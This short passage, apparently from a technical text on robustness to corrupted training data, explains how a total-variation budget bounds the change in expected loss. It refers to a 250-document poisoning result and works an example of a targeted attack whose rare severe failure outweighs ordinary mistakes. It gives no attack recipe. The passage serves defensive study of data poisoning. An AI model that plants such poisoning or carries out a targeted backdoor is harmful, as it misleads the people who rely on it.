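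Total variation distance also requires no assumption about the form of the corruption. The 250-document result concerns one behaviour under particular training settings, and it does not bound the damage from a broken sensor, a biased annotator or an untried attack. For any fixed model and bounded loss, a budget of ε bounds the change in expected loss from any corruption within that budget, including these.

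A bound on average loss can account even for a targeted attack if the loss reflects how serious each failure is. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and the worst possible failure has a loss of a million. With a budget of 1.6 in a million, the bounded-loss certificate allows the average loss to differ by up to 1.6 between clean and contaminated test data, which is more than the average loss from making an ordinary mistake on every input.
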